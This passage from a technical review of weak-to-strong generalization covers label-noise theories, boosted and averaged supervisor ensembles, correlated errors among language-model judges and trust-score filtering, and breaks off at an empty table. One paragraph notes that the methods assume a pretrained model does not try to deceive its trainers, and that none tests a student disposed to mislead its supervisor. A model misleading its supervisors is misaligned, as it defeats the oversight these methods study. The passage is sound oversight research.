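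Labeling only the easy cases that people can judge, as critics might suggest, avoids wrong labels, but it did not improve performance on hard cases when Burns and colleagues tried it in chess. Models trained only on correctly labeled easy puzzles improved on the average puzzle, but on hard puzzles they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse.

Another objection is that PGR compares the student with its supervisor and not with the same student before training. In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the untrained model of the same size. In *Trust Functions*, by Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), a 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model that answered 43.1 per cent of knowledge questions correctly supervised a 13-billion-parameter one. The larger model scored 73.8 per cent before training, 74.7 per cent after training on randomly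 selected weak labels and 81.2 per cent after training on correct ones. By OpenAI's formula, the PGR after training on weak labels is 0.83, but it would have been 0.81 with no training. Training on the weak labels produced only 12 per cent of the improvement that training on correct labels did.

This objection matters less if the aim is to elicit what a model already knows, but weak labels may not be needed for that. On many language tasks, the largest GPT-4-family models did about as well with only five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels with the confidence loss generally did better than prompting with weakly labelled examples. Burns and colleagues suspect that their set-up overstates how well prompting in particular works, since the pretraining data may have included many of these tasks.

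Burns and colleagues list further assumptions behind the hope of applying the method to models beyond human ability. They assume that a pretrained model does not try to deceive its trainers, and that it has a natural internal representation of the concept they want, such as honesty. They also assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman. None of the experiments tests whether the method would still elicit a student model's knowledge if that model were disposed to mislead its supervisor.

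EleutherAI concludes from the uneven results that developers need some correct labels, or another signal more reliable than ordinary human judgement, to check which way a student has generalised. OpenAI's team had correct labels and consulted them many times while developing its methods, although it held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets throughout the project. People supervising a model beyond their own ability would have to choose α and the stopping point without correct labels.

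## Theories of when a student corrects its teacher's errors

Ordinary training on weak labels rewards a student for copying its supervisor, yet most of OpenAI's students were more accurate than their training labels. Theories of how this can happen propose different mechanisms, but in all of them the student starts with some information about the task that the weak labels do not contain.

### Wrong labels among correctly labelled neighbours

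A weak model's errors are fixed, so repeated labelling would not average them out. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain when a student can still correct these errors, based on which examples it treats alike. An example's neighbourhood is a set of similar examples, such as the paraphrases of a sentence, and a student is robust at an example if it gives the whole neighbourhood the same label. If a wrongly labelled example has many correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student cannot fit the wrong label without contradicting the correct ones.

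Suppose ten film reviews are all favourable, and the supervisor labels eight correctly but calls the other two, A and B, unfavourable. A is similar to four of the correctly labelled reviews, and B to the other four. A robust student must give similar reviews the same label. If it calls all ten favourable, it contradicts two weak labels. If it calls only A and A's four neighbours unfavourable, it contradicts five weak labels, those on the four neighbours and on B. If it calls all ten unfavourable, it contradicts eight. The robust student that best fits the weak labels is therefore right about every review. If A and B were similar only to each other, the student could call both unfavourable, agree with all ten weak labels and repeat both mistakes.

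Lang and colleagues call the property that makes the difference expansion. Let G be the correctly labelled examples of some true class and W the wrongly labelled ones. The data have (c, q)-expansion if, for every subset U of G that makes up more than a share q of it,

share of W that neighbours U > c × (U's share of G).

The condition has to hold only for subsets that the student's possible classifiers can produce. In the example, A's four neighbours are half of G, and A is half of W, so the condition holds for any c below 1. If A and B are similar only to each other, c is zero.

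For a fully robust student that does not disagree with the weak labels too often, the main theorem gives

true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2),

where α is the supervisor's error rate on that class and must be below one half. A student that is not robust everywhere incurs an extra term. When c is zero, the bound is the obvious one, that the student's error is at most its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's own error. For the ten reviews, with c close to 1, it is 0.2 + 0.2 × (−½), or about 10 per cent. The true error is zero, so the bound is loose, but it is still half the supervisor's error. A student with no disagreement would have a negative bound, which means that no fully robust student can fit these labels exactly.

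The argument assumes that every label counts equally, so it would fail under AdaBoost's reweighting. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong and the weak learner returns the true rule in a round, AdaBoost then gives each wrong label four times the weight of a right one. The label on A then weighs as much as the labels on its four neighbours combined, so the student's robustness no longer favours the correct label.

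Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews from IMDb. Their supervisor was a crude rule that called a review favourable if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", unfavourable if it occurred less often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The rule would mislabel a review that called a film "an incredible waste of time", but not a paraphrase that called it "a horrible waste of time". The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. The researchers estimated c by generating paraphrases with language models.

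| True class | Estimated c | Supervisor's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Favourable | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory correctly distinguished the class on which the student improved from the one on which it did not. The student also did better than chance on reviews that the rule had left unlabelled, with worst-case errors of 16 and 29 per cent. A companion theorem about unlabelled examples explains this through their labelled neighbours. The evidence covers only two classes in one dataset, and c is estimated heuristically because finding the subset that expands least is computationally intractable.

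Whether a student corrects its supervisor's errors depends as much on the student's representation as on the errors themselves. A student that only counts words could copy the supervisor's rule exactly, including all its mistakes, by giving a large positive weight to "incredible", a large negative weight to "horrible" and no weight to any other word.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests that expansion might come from examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the supervisor recognises, and a hard one, which it misses. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these examples correctly, and the student can then learn the hard pattern from them.

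### Harmful and harmless overfitting

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes this process under gradient descent. Each input has three patches, two carrying signals about the label and one containing only noise. The easy signal for a class always looks the same, whereas the hard signal can appear with either sign. The supervisor is a linear network that adds up the patches. It cannot treat a signal and its negative as evidence for the same class, so its predictions are no better than chance on inputs that contain only hard signals. The student has a hidden layer, so it can use some units to detect the positive form of a hard signal and others to detect the negative form.

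In their simulation, 40 per cent of inputs had only easy signals, 30 per cent only hard ones and 30 per cent both. The supervisor was right 85 per cent of the time, as one would expect if it guessed on the hard-only inputs and got nearly everything else right. About three-quarters of the inputs containing a hard signal therefore had correct labels, enough for a student to learn what the signal means. The result depended on the number of weak labels:

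- With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them but was only about as accurate as its supervisor on new inputs.
- With 2,000 labels, it became more accurate than its supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, it was nearly perfect on new inputs early in training, when it still contradicted most of the wrong labels. Further training fitted those labels and eroded the gain.

The first two cases show that fitting wrong labels can be harmful or harmless. When data are scarce, the student fits most labels by memorising each input's noise patch, and what it learns about the signals is a by-product. Oh and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the size of

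n p² s⁴ / (σ⁴ d),

where n is the number of weak labels, p the share of inputs with both signals, s the strength of the hard signal, σ the strength of the noise and d the dimension of a patch. Above one constant the student's error is close to zero, and below another it remains proportional to the share of hard-only inputs. In the simulation the quantity is about 0.5 with 75 labels and 13.5 with 2,000. If inputs with both signals were half as common, the student would need four times as many labels.

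The loss of accuracy in the third case resembles what happens in boosting. Suppose the student favours the correct answer by 3 units on every input with a hard signal. Under the logistic loss, each wrong label then has about 20 times the influence of a correct one. Correct labels are three times as common on these inputs, so the wrong labels have nearly seven times as much influence in total. Oh and colleagues offer this imbalance as an intuitive explanation for why the student forgets the hard signal, but they leave a proof open.

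They also looked for this pattern in modified images of handwritten digits. With 500 weak labels, the student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 labels, but only 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory, but the student's accuracy varied between runs by about as much as these differences.

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) proves a similar transition for linear classifiers. The supervisor is barely better than chance, and the student can represent the supervisor's rule exactly and fits every weak label. As the problem grows, the student's accuracy still tends to 100 per cent if the number of weak labels grows fast enough, but it tends to 50 per cent if that number grows too slowly.

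This works because the direction that determines the true label stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. Each weak label contains a faint trace of the truth, and with enough labels these traces add up to more than the errors, which are spread over many directions that the student's features play down. If λ is the ratio of the surviving true signal to everything else in the student's rule, its accuracy is

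½ + arctan(λ)/π,

which is 53 per cent at λ = 0.1, 75 per cent at λ = 1 and 97 per cent at λ = 10. A student with the same features as its supervisor gains nothing, so a model cannot improve itself in this way. But a student with better features can succeed on many weak labels in cases where it would fail on the few correct labels that trained the supervisor.

The theorem also puts an upper limit on the number of weak labels, and Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the features. Such imitation may have contributed to the late decline in Oh and colleagues' simulation, where 20,000 labels were ten times the dimension of a patch. On hard-only inputs, their supervisor's guesses follow a fixed rule that depends on how the noise patch lines up with its weights, and a student with enough examples could learn that rule.

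### Misfit

Charikar and colleagues measure the student's gain by how far it departs from its supervisor. They consider models that predict a number, with error measured as the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and its supervisor's. They prove that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

if the student finds the best possible fit to its supervisor and the functions it can choose from meet two conditions. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every average of two of its members, and it must include the true function. The student is then the point of the set closest to the supervisor. Lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

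Suppose two equally common kinds of question both have the true answer 5, and the student must give the same answer to both. If the supervisor answers 8 to one kind and 4 to the other, its mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The student's best fit is 6, which has a squared error of 1 and a misfit (the mean squared difference from the supervisor's answers) of 4. If the supervisor had answered 6 to both kinds, the student would have copied it, with no misfit and no gain. Training removes only the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent.

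A large misfit can also mean lost accuracy. If the true answers were 8 and 4, the student would still answer 6 to both and the misfit would still be 4, but all of it would be lost accuracy. Charikar and colleagues showed this by swapping the roles of their strong and weak models. The misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost instead of the accuracy it gained. The same happened when both models had too little pretraining data, because the larger one then learned the worse representation.

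They also propose subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and choosing the student with the lowest result. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule identified the best of eight students. However, it predicted an error of at most 0.90, and the actual error was 1.07, probably because the student could not represent the true function exactly. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, and measuring that requires correct labels.

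*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the inequality to classification. Ordinary classifiers do not form a convex set, so the student averages the predictions of k classifiers, which adds an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The student must also minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, with the two distributions in the reverse of the order used in ordinary training.

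With k = 100, Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained linear classifiers on top of GPT-2 models for four language datasets. Every student had a lower loss than its supervisor, and larger students had both more misfit and lower loss. Contrary to the inequality, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. The inequality assumes that the student can represent the truth, and they attribute much of the discrepancy to this assumption failing, since even students trained on correct labels had a substantial loss. Misfit and gain matched more closely when they replaced the true labels with the predictions of the best strong model.

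### Randomness and bias in the supervisor

A student may also gain by ignoring errors that stem from the particular data its supervisor was trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) imagine retraining the supervisor many times on fresh data. Suppose the true answer is 5, and half of the retrained supervisors answer 8 while the other half answer 4. Their average squared error is 5. A student that gave their average answer, 6, would have a squared error of 1. The difference of 4 is the variance of the supervisors' answers, and the remaining 1 is their bias, which averaging cannot remove.

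A real student is trained by only one supervisor, so the average in the theorem is over all the supervisors that could have produced the same student. If the student is insensitive to details that differ between these supervisors, it can approximate that average. The result does not require a convex set or a student that can represent the truth, and it allows for dependence between student and supervisor.

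Xu and colleagues analyse one case in which a student corrects its supervisor's errors. The student is very large and has fewer weak labels (n) than input dimensions (d). The gain is B(1 − n/d), where B is the variance of each of the supervisor's weights. More weak labels make the student a closer copy of its supervisor, so the gain falls from 0.75B when n is a quarter of d to 0.1B when n is nine-tenths of d. This case is favourable because random variation accounts for nearly all of the supervisor's weights, so the student loses little by learning only part of them.

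In experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen models, students trained on the averaged predictions of several supervisors had consistently lower losses than students with one supervisor. But bias made up much more of the students' loss than variance did, and larger students improved mainly by reducing bias. Removing random variation therefore seems to explain only a small part of the larger students' improvement.

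The theory also predicts that confident students do better, which would support OpenAI's confidence loss. The results are mixed. In Xu and colleagues' accuracy figures for two reward-modelling datasets, the confidence loss beat ordinary training for all six pairs of models on one dataset but for only one of six on the other.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about bias. They study a linear student that fits the weak labels while a penalty pulls it back towards its pretrained state. If the fit and the penalty have equal weight, the student's squared error is at least a quarter of the sum of the supervisor's squared bias and the pretrained model's squared bias, however many weak labels it has. The student may still beat its supervisor, but its error cannot approach zero.

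Their alternative is to show the strong model a few weak labels as examples and let it write new labels. In one case the weak model Falcon-7B, told to answer like a pirate, wrongly named John Wayne as the star of a film. GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style from other examples and correctly named Paul Newman.

### Regularisation

Behrad Moniri and Hamed Hassani, in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, examine how much of the student's gain could come from compensating for a poorly trained supervisor. Their student and supervisor are both linear models with an L2 (ridge) penalty. As a simplified example, suppose the true weights have a squared length of 1, and an under-penalised supervisor has added random error of the same length at right angles to them. The supervisor's squared error is 1. A student whose penalty halves all of the supervisor's weights has a squared error of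 ¼ + ¼ = ½. If the supervisor had halved its own weights, its squared error would already be ½, and further shrinking would only increase it.

The theorem generalises this. The supervisor's best penalty is σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance in its correct labels, d the number of inputs and n the number of labels. With unit noise, 500 inputs and 2,000 labels, it is 0.25. A student with an ordinary ridge penalty can beat the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty is smaller than this best value. In that case, a student with more weak labels than inputs needs only a small enough penalty of its own. A student with fewer weak labels than inputs needs a penalty within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works.

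A student can beat even a perfectly tuned supervisor if its penalty is lighter on the right weights. Moniri and Hassani model pretraining as a direction in which the penalty is much lighter. The benefit grows with the square of the correlation between that direction and the true weights, so a correlation of 0.5 brings a quarter of the benefit of a perfect match at the same settings. In their simulations with the best-tuned supervisor, only students whose lightly penalised direction was well aligned with the true weights beat the supervisor. This gain requires pretraining, but a student can beat a badly tuned supervisor without it. In experiments with a badly tuned supervisor, it would therefore be easy to credit pretraining for a gain that didn't need it.

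### How these assumptions differ from weak learning

Boosting assumes that the weak learner beats guessing on every weighting of the data. When the labels are correct, this guarantees that the learner predicts the true labels better than chance, but when the labels come from a weak supervisor, a classifier can beat guessing by copying the supervisor's mistakes. Theories of weak-to-strong training replace this guarantee with assumptions about the student that do not come from the supervisor's labels. The closest counterpart in boosting is Kalai and Servedio's okay learner, which must correlate with the true labels.

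| Account | What the student must bring | Systematic errors likely to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | A sense of similarity that links wrong labels to correct ones | Those whose neighbours are also mislabelled |
| Oh and colleagues | The ability to represent hard signals | Those on signals that rarely occur with an easy one, and others after overtraining |
| Wu and Sahai | Features in which the true rule stands out | Those that also stand out in the student's features, given enough labels |
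| Charikar and colleagues, Mulgund and Pabbaraju | A set of functions that includes the truth | Those that the student can represent |
| Xu and colleagues | Insensitivity to which supervisor it had | Those that retrained supervisors share |
| Moniri and Hassani | A penalty that favours the true weights | Those in directions that the penalty spares |

Several entries in the last column are inferences from the theorems. These assumptions are weaker than boosting's in one respect, because they need to hold only for the data the student sees and not for every reweighting of it.

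The supervisor described earlier approves every answer with a citation and never checks whether the source exists, so its labels cannot show whether invented sources are acceptable. If pretraining has taught the student to group answers with invented sources together with other unacceptable answers, expansion favours correcting the supervisor. Given the same weak labels, a student that instead groups answers by whether they have a citation copies the mistake.

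### Evidence from language models

The theories differ on whether a student can improve on a supervisor whose rule it can represent. In the misfit account it cannot, because the theorem assumes that the student finds the best fit over the whole distribution, which in this case is a perfect copy of the supervisor. Wu and Sahai's student has only a finite sample, so it can improve if the labels are few enough relative to its features. OpenAI's science-question test, in which the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, produced almost no gain. That agrees with the misfit account, but it could also be the imitation that Wu and Sahai expect when labels are plentiful.

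OpenAI's finding that early stopping helps supports Oh and colleagues less than it first appears to. Their simulated student lost its advantage during many passes through the same 20,000 examples. OpenAI's reward models began to get worse within their first pass, which suggests the supervisor's recurring mistakes were the cause. Agnostic boosting theory also predicts that effect.

The misfit and variance accounts have been tested most directly on language models, and both predicted the direction of the effects better than their size. The expansion account made the sharpest prediction, naming a class on which the student would fail to improve, but the supervisor in that test was a two-word rule, not a language model. Estimating expansion also requires knowing which weak labels are wrong. Misfit can be measured without any correct labels, but its value is the same whether the student has corrected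 its supervisor or merely failed to learn from it.

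## Boosted ensembles of weak supervisors

Theories of weak-to-strong training mostly concern how a student can improve on a given supervisor. Two papers have instead used boosting to combine several weak models into a better supervisor. Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, boosted small classifiers. *EnsemW2S* later extended the idea to language models that write out their answers.

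Both methods boost the supervisors on questions with known answers, so the booster reweights only correct labels. The ensemble then labels new questions, and the student trains on those labels in the ordinary way. The theorems and experiments on noisy labels would apply directly only to a method that reweights the weak labels while training the student.

### How EnsemW2S boosts language models

AdaBoost expects a classifier with two possible outputs. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and chooses each one from a vocabulary of thousands. *EnsemW2S* therefore treats every token of a correct answer as a training example with its own weight. The weights start out equal, and each round has four steps:

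1. Draw tokens at random in proportion to their weights, and fine-tune a new weak model on the answers that contain them. Only the drawn tokens count towards the loss.
2. Compute the model's weighted error ε, the total weight of the tokens it predicts wrongly.
3. Give the model a vote α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre)), where ε_pre is the error of the pretrained weak model before any fine-tuning.
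4. Multiply the weight of each wrongly predicted token by e^α, then rescale the weights so that they sum to one.

The second term of the vote replaces AdaBoost's baseline of 50 per cent error with the pretrained model's error. Suppose the pretrained model gets 70 per cent of tokens wrong and the new model gets 60 per cent wrong. AdaBoost would give the new model a negative vote, although 40 per cent accuracy is far better than guessing among thousands of tokens. With the second term, its vote is 0.44. Step 4 then raises the new model's weighted error to ε_pre, or 70 per cent, just as AdaBoost raises the last classifier's error to 50 per cent. The next model has to learn something new to get below 70 per cent, and boosting stops if it doesn't.

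To label a new question, the ensemble averages the models' next-token probabilities, weighting each model by its vote. It samples a token from this average, and every model continues from that token. On multiple-choice questions, the label is the option that best matches the generated answer.

*EnsemW2S* includes a theorem that training error falls exponentially as the ensemble grows. The proof requires the normalising factor in step 4 to be below 1. But the paper's formula for this factor is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε_pre), which is above 1 whenever the new model beats the pretrained one (1.33 in the example). The bound therefore gives no guarantee about training error, and only its experiments support the method.

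### What the student gained

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models, with up to five 3-billion-parameter supervisors and a 7-billion-parameter student. The supervisors trained on one half of each dataset with correct labels and then labelled the other half. The student trained on both halves. The table gives percentage accuracy on science questions (ARC), questions about how one quantity affects another (Quartz) and mathematics problems (Math-MC).

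| | ARC | Quartz | Math-MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 54.0 | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| Boosted supervisors | 57.0 | 85.2 | 64.0 |
| Student, supervisors' correct labels only | 56.0 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| Student, with one supervisor's labels added | 56.7 | 85.0 | 62.9 |
| Student, with boosted supervisors' labels added | 58.7 | 88.1 | 65.0 |
| Student trained on correct labels (ceiling) | 59.4 | 88.8 | 65.9 |

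Boosting the supervisors raised the student's accuracy by two to three percentage points and brought it within a point of the ceiling. The third row matters because this student, unlike OpenAI's, also had correct labels for half of the data. Adding one supervisor's labels to the correct ones improved the student's accuracy by at most 1.5 points, while adding the boosted ensemble's labels improved it by 2.1 to 4.6 points. Boosting still raised the student's accuracy when the supervisors trained on easy questions and labelled hard ones, by 1.3 points on ARC and 2.4 on Quartz.

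A second set of experiments used 15 pairs of older Pythia models, and these students trained only on weak labels. On Quartz, boosting improved the student in all 15 pairs, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Yet the accuracy of the labels on the student's training questions never changed by more than about 0.6 points. In the easy-to-hard version, boosting made the labels less accurate in 12 pairs, but the student improved in 13. The students may have improved because an ensemble's mistakes are harder to imitate than a single model's, though the paper does not test this. The number of boosting rounds also ranged from two to five for the same 70-million-parameter supervisor, depending on the student, and choosing it separately for each pair could favour the boosted results.

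*EnsemW2S* also tested giving five models equal votes. With the 3-billion-parameter supervisors and random splits, this ensemble was less accurate than a single model on all three datasets. On Quartz, it scored 76.0 per cent and the single model scored 81.3. The paper describes equal voting as similar to bagging, but bagging also trains every model on an unweighted resample. The result may only show that the later boosted models are poor and need small votes.

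### Bagging and boosting on the same questions

Sang and colleagues did compare boosting with true bagging. They used SciQ, a set of science exam questions, which they turned into judgements of whether a proposed answer is correct. The supervisors were copies of GPT-2 small trained on 10,000 correctly labelled examples, with 17 in the bagged ensemble and three in each boosted ensemble. The students were larger GPT-2 models. The table again gives accuracy in per cent.

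| Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Medium student | Large student | XL student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, bagging experiment | 66.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Bagging | 68.9 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| Single model, boosting experiment | 68.5 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| AdaBoost | 68.6 | 67.1 | 67.5 | 67.6 |
| Gradient boosting | 69.5 | 67.2 | 68.8 | 67.9 |

AdaBoost did not help any of the students. Bagging looks better, but it started from a weaker single model. Compared with the single model in the boosting experiment, bagging improved two students by less than a point and made the third slightly worse. With 2,000 test examples, each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point, so the results are not precise enough to show which method is best.

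The accuracy of the individual boosted models shows more clearly what went wrong. AdaBoost's first supervisor was right 68.5 per cent of the time, its second 63.8 per cent and its third 52 per cent. If the votes depended on these accuracies, the first model would outvote the other two combined, and the ensemble would always give the first model's answer. (AdaBoost actually computes votes from weighted training error, but the ensemble's accuracy of 68.6 per cent suggests a similar outcome.)

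Sang and colleagues found that the later models could hardly reduce their training loss, because reweighting had concentrated the training on difficult questions. Dietterich saw a similar effect on mislabelled data, but here the labels were correct. If GPT-2 has not learned a scientific fact and cannot infer it from the other questions, it has no more basis for predicting the correct answer than a wrong one. Boosting can therefore fail on clean labels when the weak model lacks the knowledge to predict them. Bagging avoids this problem, just as it withstood label noise, because it never concentrates on the examples that earlier models got wrong.

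*EnsemW2S* reports much better results for AdaBoost on SciQ. With GPT-2 medium as the supervisor and GPT-2 large as the student, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose above 100 per cent. In the easy-to-hard version, however, the smallest and largest pairs of models gained nothing, even though their supervisors had become more accurate. The two papers' results may differ partly because of how capable the supervisors are, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

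### Boosting the student instead

No weak-to-strong experiment appears to have boosted the student itself. Such an experiment would fine-tune a student on weak labels, give more weight to the examples where the student disagrees with the weak label, fine-tune a second student on the reweighted data, and combine the two students' predictions. A fair baseline would be an ensemble of the same number of students, each fine-tuned on an unweighted resample of the same weak labels.

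*EnsemW2S* acknowledges that AdaBoost can struggle with noisy data when it puts too much emphasis on misclassified examples. Its version of AdaBoost could be even more sensitive to noise if it were run on weak labels. Suppose a new model always predicts the true token, so it disagrees only with the wrong labels. AdaBoost would then give the wrong labels half of the weight, whereas step 4 would give them a share of ε_pre, or 70 per cent in the earlier example.

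The closest evidence comes from weakly supervised learning, in which several unreliable sources label the training data. *Local Boosting for Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the standard way of combining boosted learners hardly works there because of the noisy labels. The proposed alternative, LocalBoost, trains each new learner on a region where the ensemble makes errors, and considers which source probably labelled an example. It outperformed ordinary boosting on seven datasets. These results support the warning from the noise experiments, but the paper does not test whether a strong pretrained student would have the same problem.

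### Averaging supervisors and learning whom to trust

Plain averaging is the simplest alternative to boosting. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) averaged the labels of three weak models that differed only in their random seeds. On three image datasets where the supervisors faced unfamiliar data, such as scans from a new hospital, averaging improved the student by 1.9 to 4.4 points over using one supervisor. On text, it made the student slightly worse in six of seven comparisons and 0.1 points better in the other.

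Their own method, RAVEN, learns a weight for each supervisor and trains the student on the weighted average of their labels, alternating between updating the student and updating the weights. The student could reduce its loss simply by giving more weight to whichever supervisor already agrees with it, so RAVEN begins with equal weights and uses only examples on which all supervisors agree. It outperformed plain averaging in all ten of these comparisons, and it usually gave the most accurate supervisor the highest weight. Using one weight per supervisor worked better than using a separate weight for every supervisor on every example.

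RAVEN's weights move towards labels that match the student's predictions, whereas AdaBoost gives more weight to examples whose labels disagree with its predictions. This should make RAVEN less vulnerable to scattered errors but more vulnerable to mistakes that the supervisors share. Three supervisors that are each right 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors, agree on 37 per cent of yes-or-no questions and are right on 93 per cent of those. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are still right only 70 per cent of the time.

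More elaborate ways of combining supervisors do not necessarily help. The method in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* treats the supervisors' labels as a small sample of possible opinions and trains the student to estimate the wider distribution. When Jeon and colleagues tested their own implementation of it, the student was less accurate than its weak supervisor in all seven text comparisons.

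### Whether the supervisors' errors are independent

If 11 supervisors are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 92 per cent of the time. Language models' errors are far from independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two of 71 models on one leaderboard both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices among the wrong options. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of it, since two models that were right would then appear to share an error.

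Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The ten judges were five open-weight models with two prompts each, and they chose the better of two chatbot responses. With a correlation of 0.21, they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges at that correlation would never raise this number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. The formula behind these figures describes how much the average error rate varies, not how accurate a majority vote will be.

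Majority voting also improved accuracy less than it would have if the models' errors were independent. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 per cent accuracy, and their majority vote reached 93 per cent. With independent errors, it would have reached about 98 per cent. On a second dataset, about safety, the majority vote was less accurate (68 per cent) than the models were on average (71 per cent). The models came from three different companies, but their errors had correlations of 0.56 and 0.60 on the two datasets.

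Changing only a judge's training seed adds little independence. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This may partly explain why averaging three seeds did not help Jeon and colleagues' students on text. Using a different type of judge may not make errors independent either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between language models and models built specifically to make decisions.

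A majority vote can reject correct answers that some of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. The best single model scored 90.5 per cent, though a supervisor without correct labels would not know which model that was.

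Boosting does not need independent errors, because it trains each new model to be right where the earlier ones were wrong. But it can do this only on questions with known answers, and the benefit may not carry over to harder questions. In 14 of the 15 pairs in the Pythia experiments, supervisors trained on easy Quartz questions were less accurate on hard ones after boosting. The Qwen supervisors became more accurate on the hard questions.

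Voting may also mainly remove errors that a student could have corrected without it. This is an inference from OpenAI's test with randomly flipped labels, in which the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Suppose all supervisors fail on the same recognisable 15 per cent of questions, and each errs at random on 15 per cent of the rest. One supervisor is then right 72 per cent of the time, and a majority of three 80 per cent. A student with enough labels can average out the random errors and reach 85 per cent in either case. Measured against a perfect ceiling, its PGR would fall from 0.46 with one supervisor to 0.26 with three, because the supervision became more accurate and the student did not. Voting would still help a student that had too few labels to average out the errors.

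More diverse supervisors should therefore help most when their systematic errors differ. In the experiments of Hossain and colleagues, the error correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five weaker judges to six frontier judges raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, even though it made the average judge much less accurate. The student's errors matter too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports that, across 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks, the student's gain from training had a correlation of −0.85 with its similarity to the supervisor. The correlation is −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. The paper also finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so better supervisors may also be less independent.

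Without correct labels, none of these methods can detect a mistake that every supervisor makes. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that disagreements among supervisors reveal their individual errors but not the error they share. They also prove that the best way to weight supervisors depends on which errors the student inherits.

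## Filtering weak labels and training with robust losses

Correct labels can reveal a mistake that every supervisor makes, and people may have correct labels for a related task even when nobody can label the task at hand. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use such labels to train a filter, which they call a trust function, to estimate how likely a weak supervisor is to be right on each question. The student then trains only on the weak labels with the highest scores.

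### Learning which labels to trust

The method has four steps:

1. The weak supervisor answers questions for which the researchers have correct answers, and they mark each answer right or wrong.
2. For each answer, they record the supervisor's hidden state, which is the list of numbers in its last layer at the final token. A small network learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right.
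3. The supervisor labels questions from the target task, and the network gives each label a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains on the n labels with the highest scores.

The filter therefore needs correct labels, but not for the target task. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to five other multiple-choice datasets. For mathematics, they trained it on one problem set and applied it to a harder one. In chess, the training and target puzzles came from the same database, so the filter did not have to transfer.

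A common measure of such a score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct label above a random wrong one. In a chess test, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. It fell to 0.56, barely better than chance, when a network trained on chess scored multiple-choice answers, so the network has to be trained with correct labels from the same type of task as the labels it scores.

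### Results by domain

The table gives recovery, which is the improvement from weak labels as a share of the improvement from correct labels. Unlike PGR, recovery uses the untrained student as its baseline. All methods used the same number of examples. The last column counts how many students did significantly better, about the same, or significantly worse with trust-filtered labels compared with correct ones.

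| Domain | Random weak labels | Supervisor's most confident labels | Highest trust scores | Against correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
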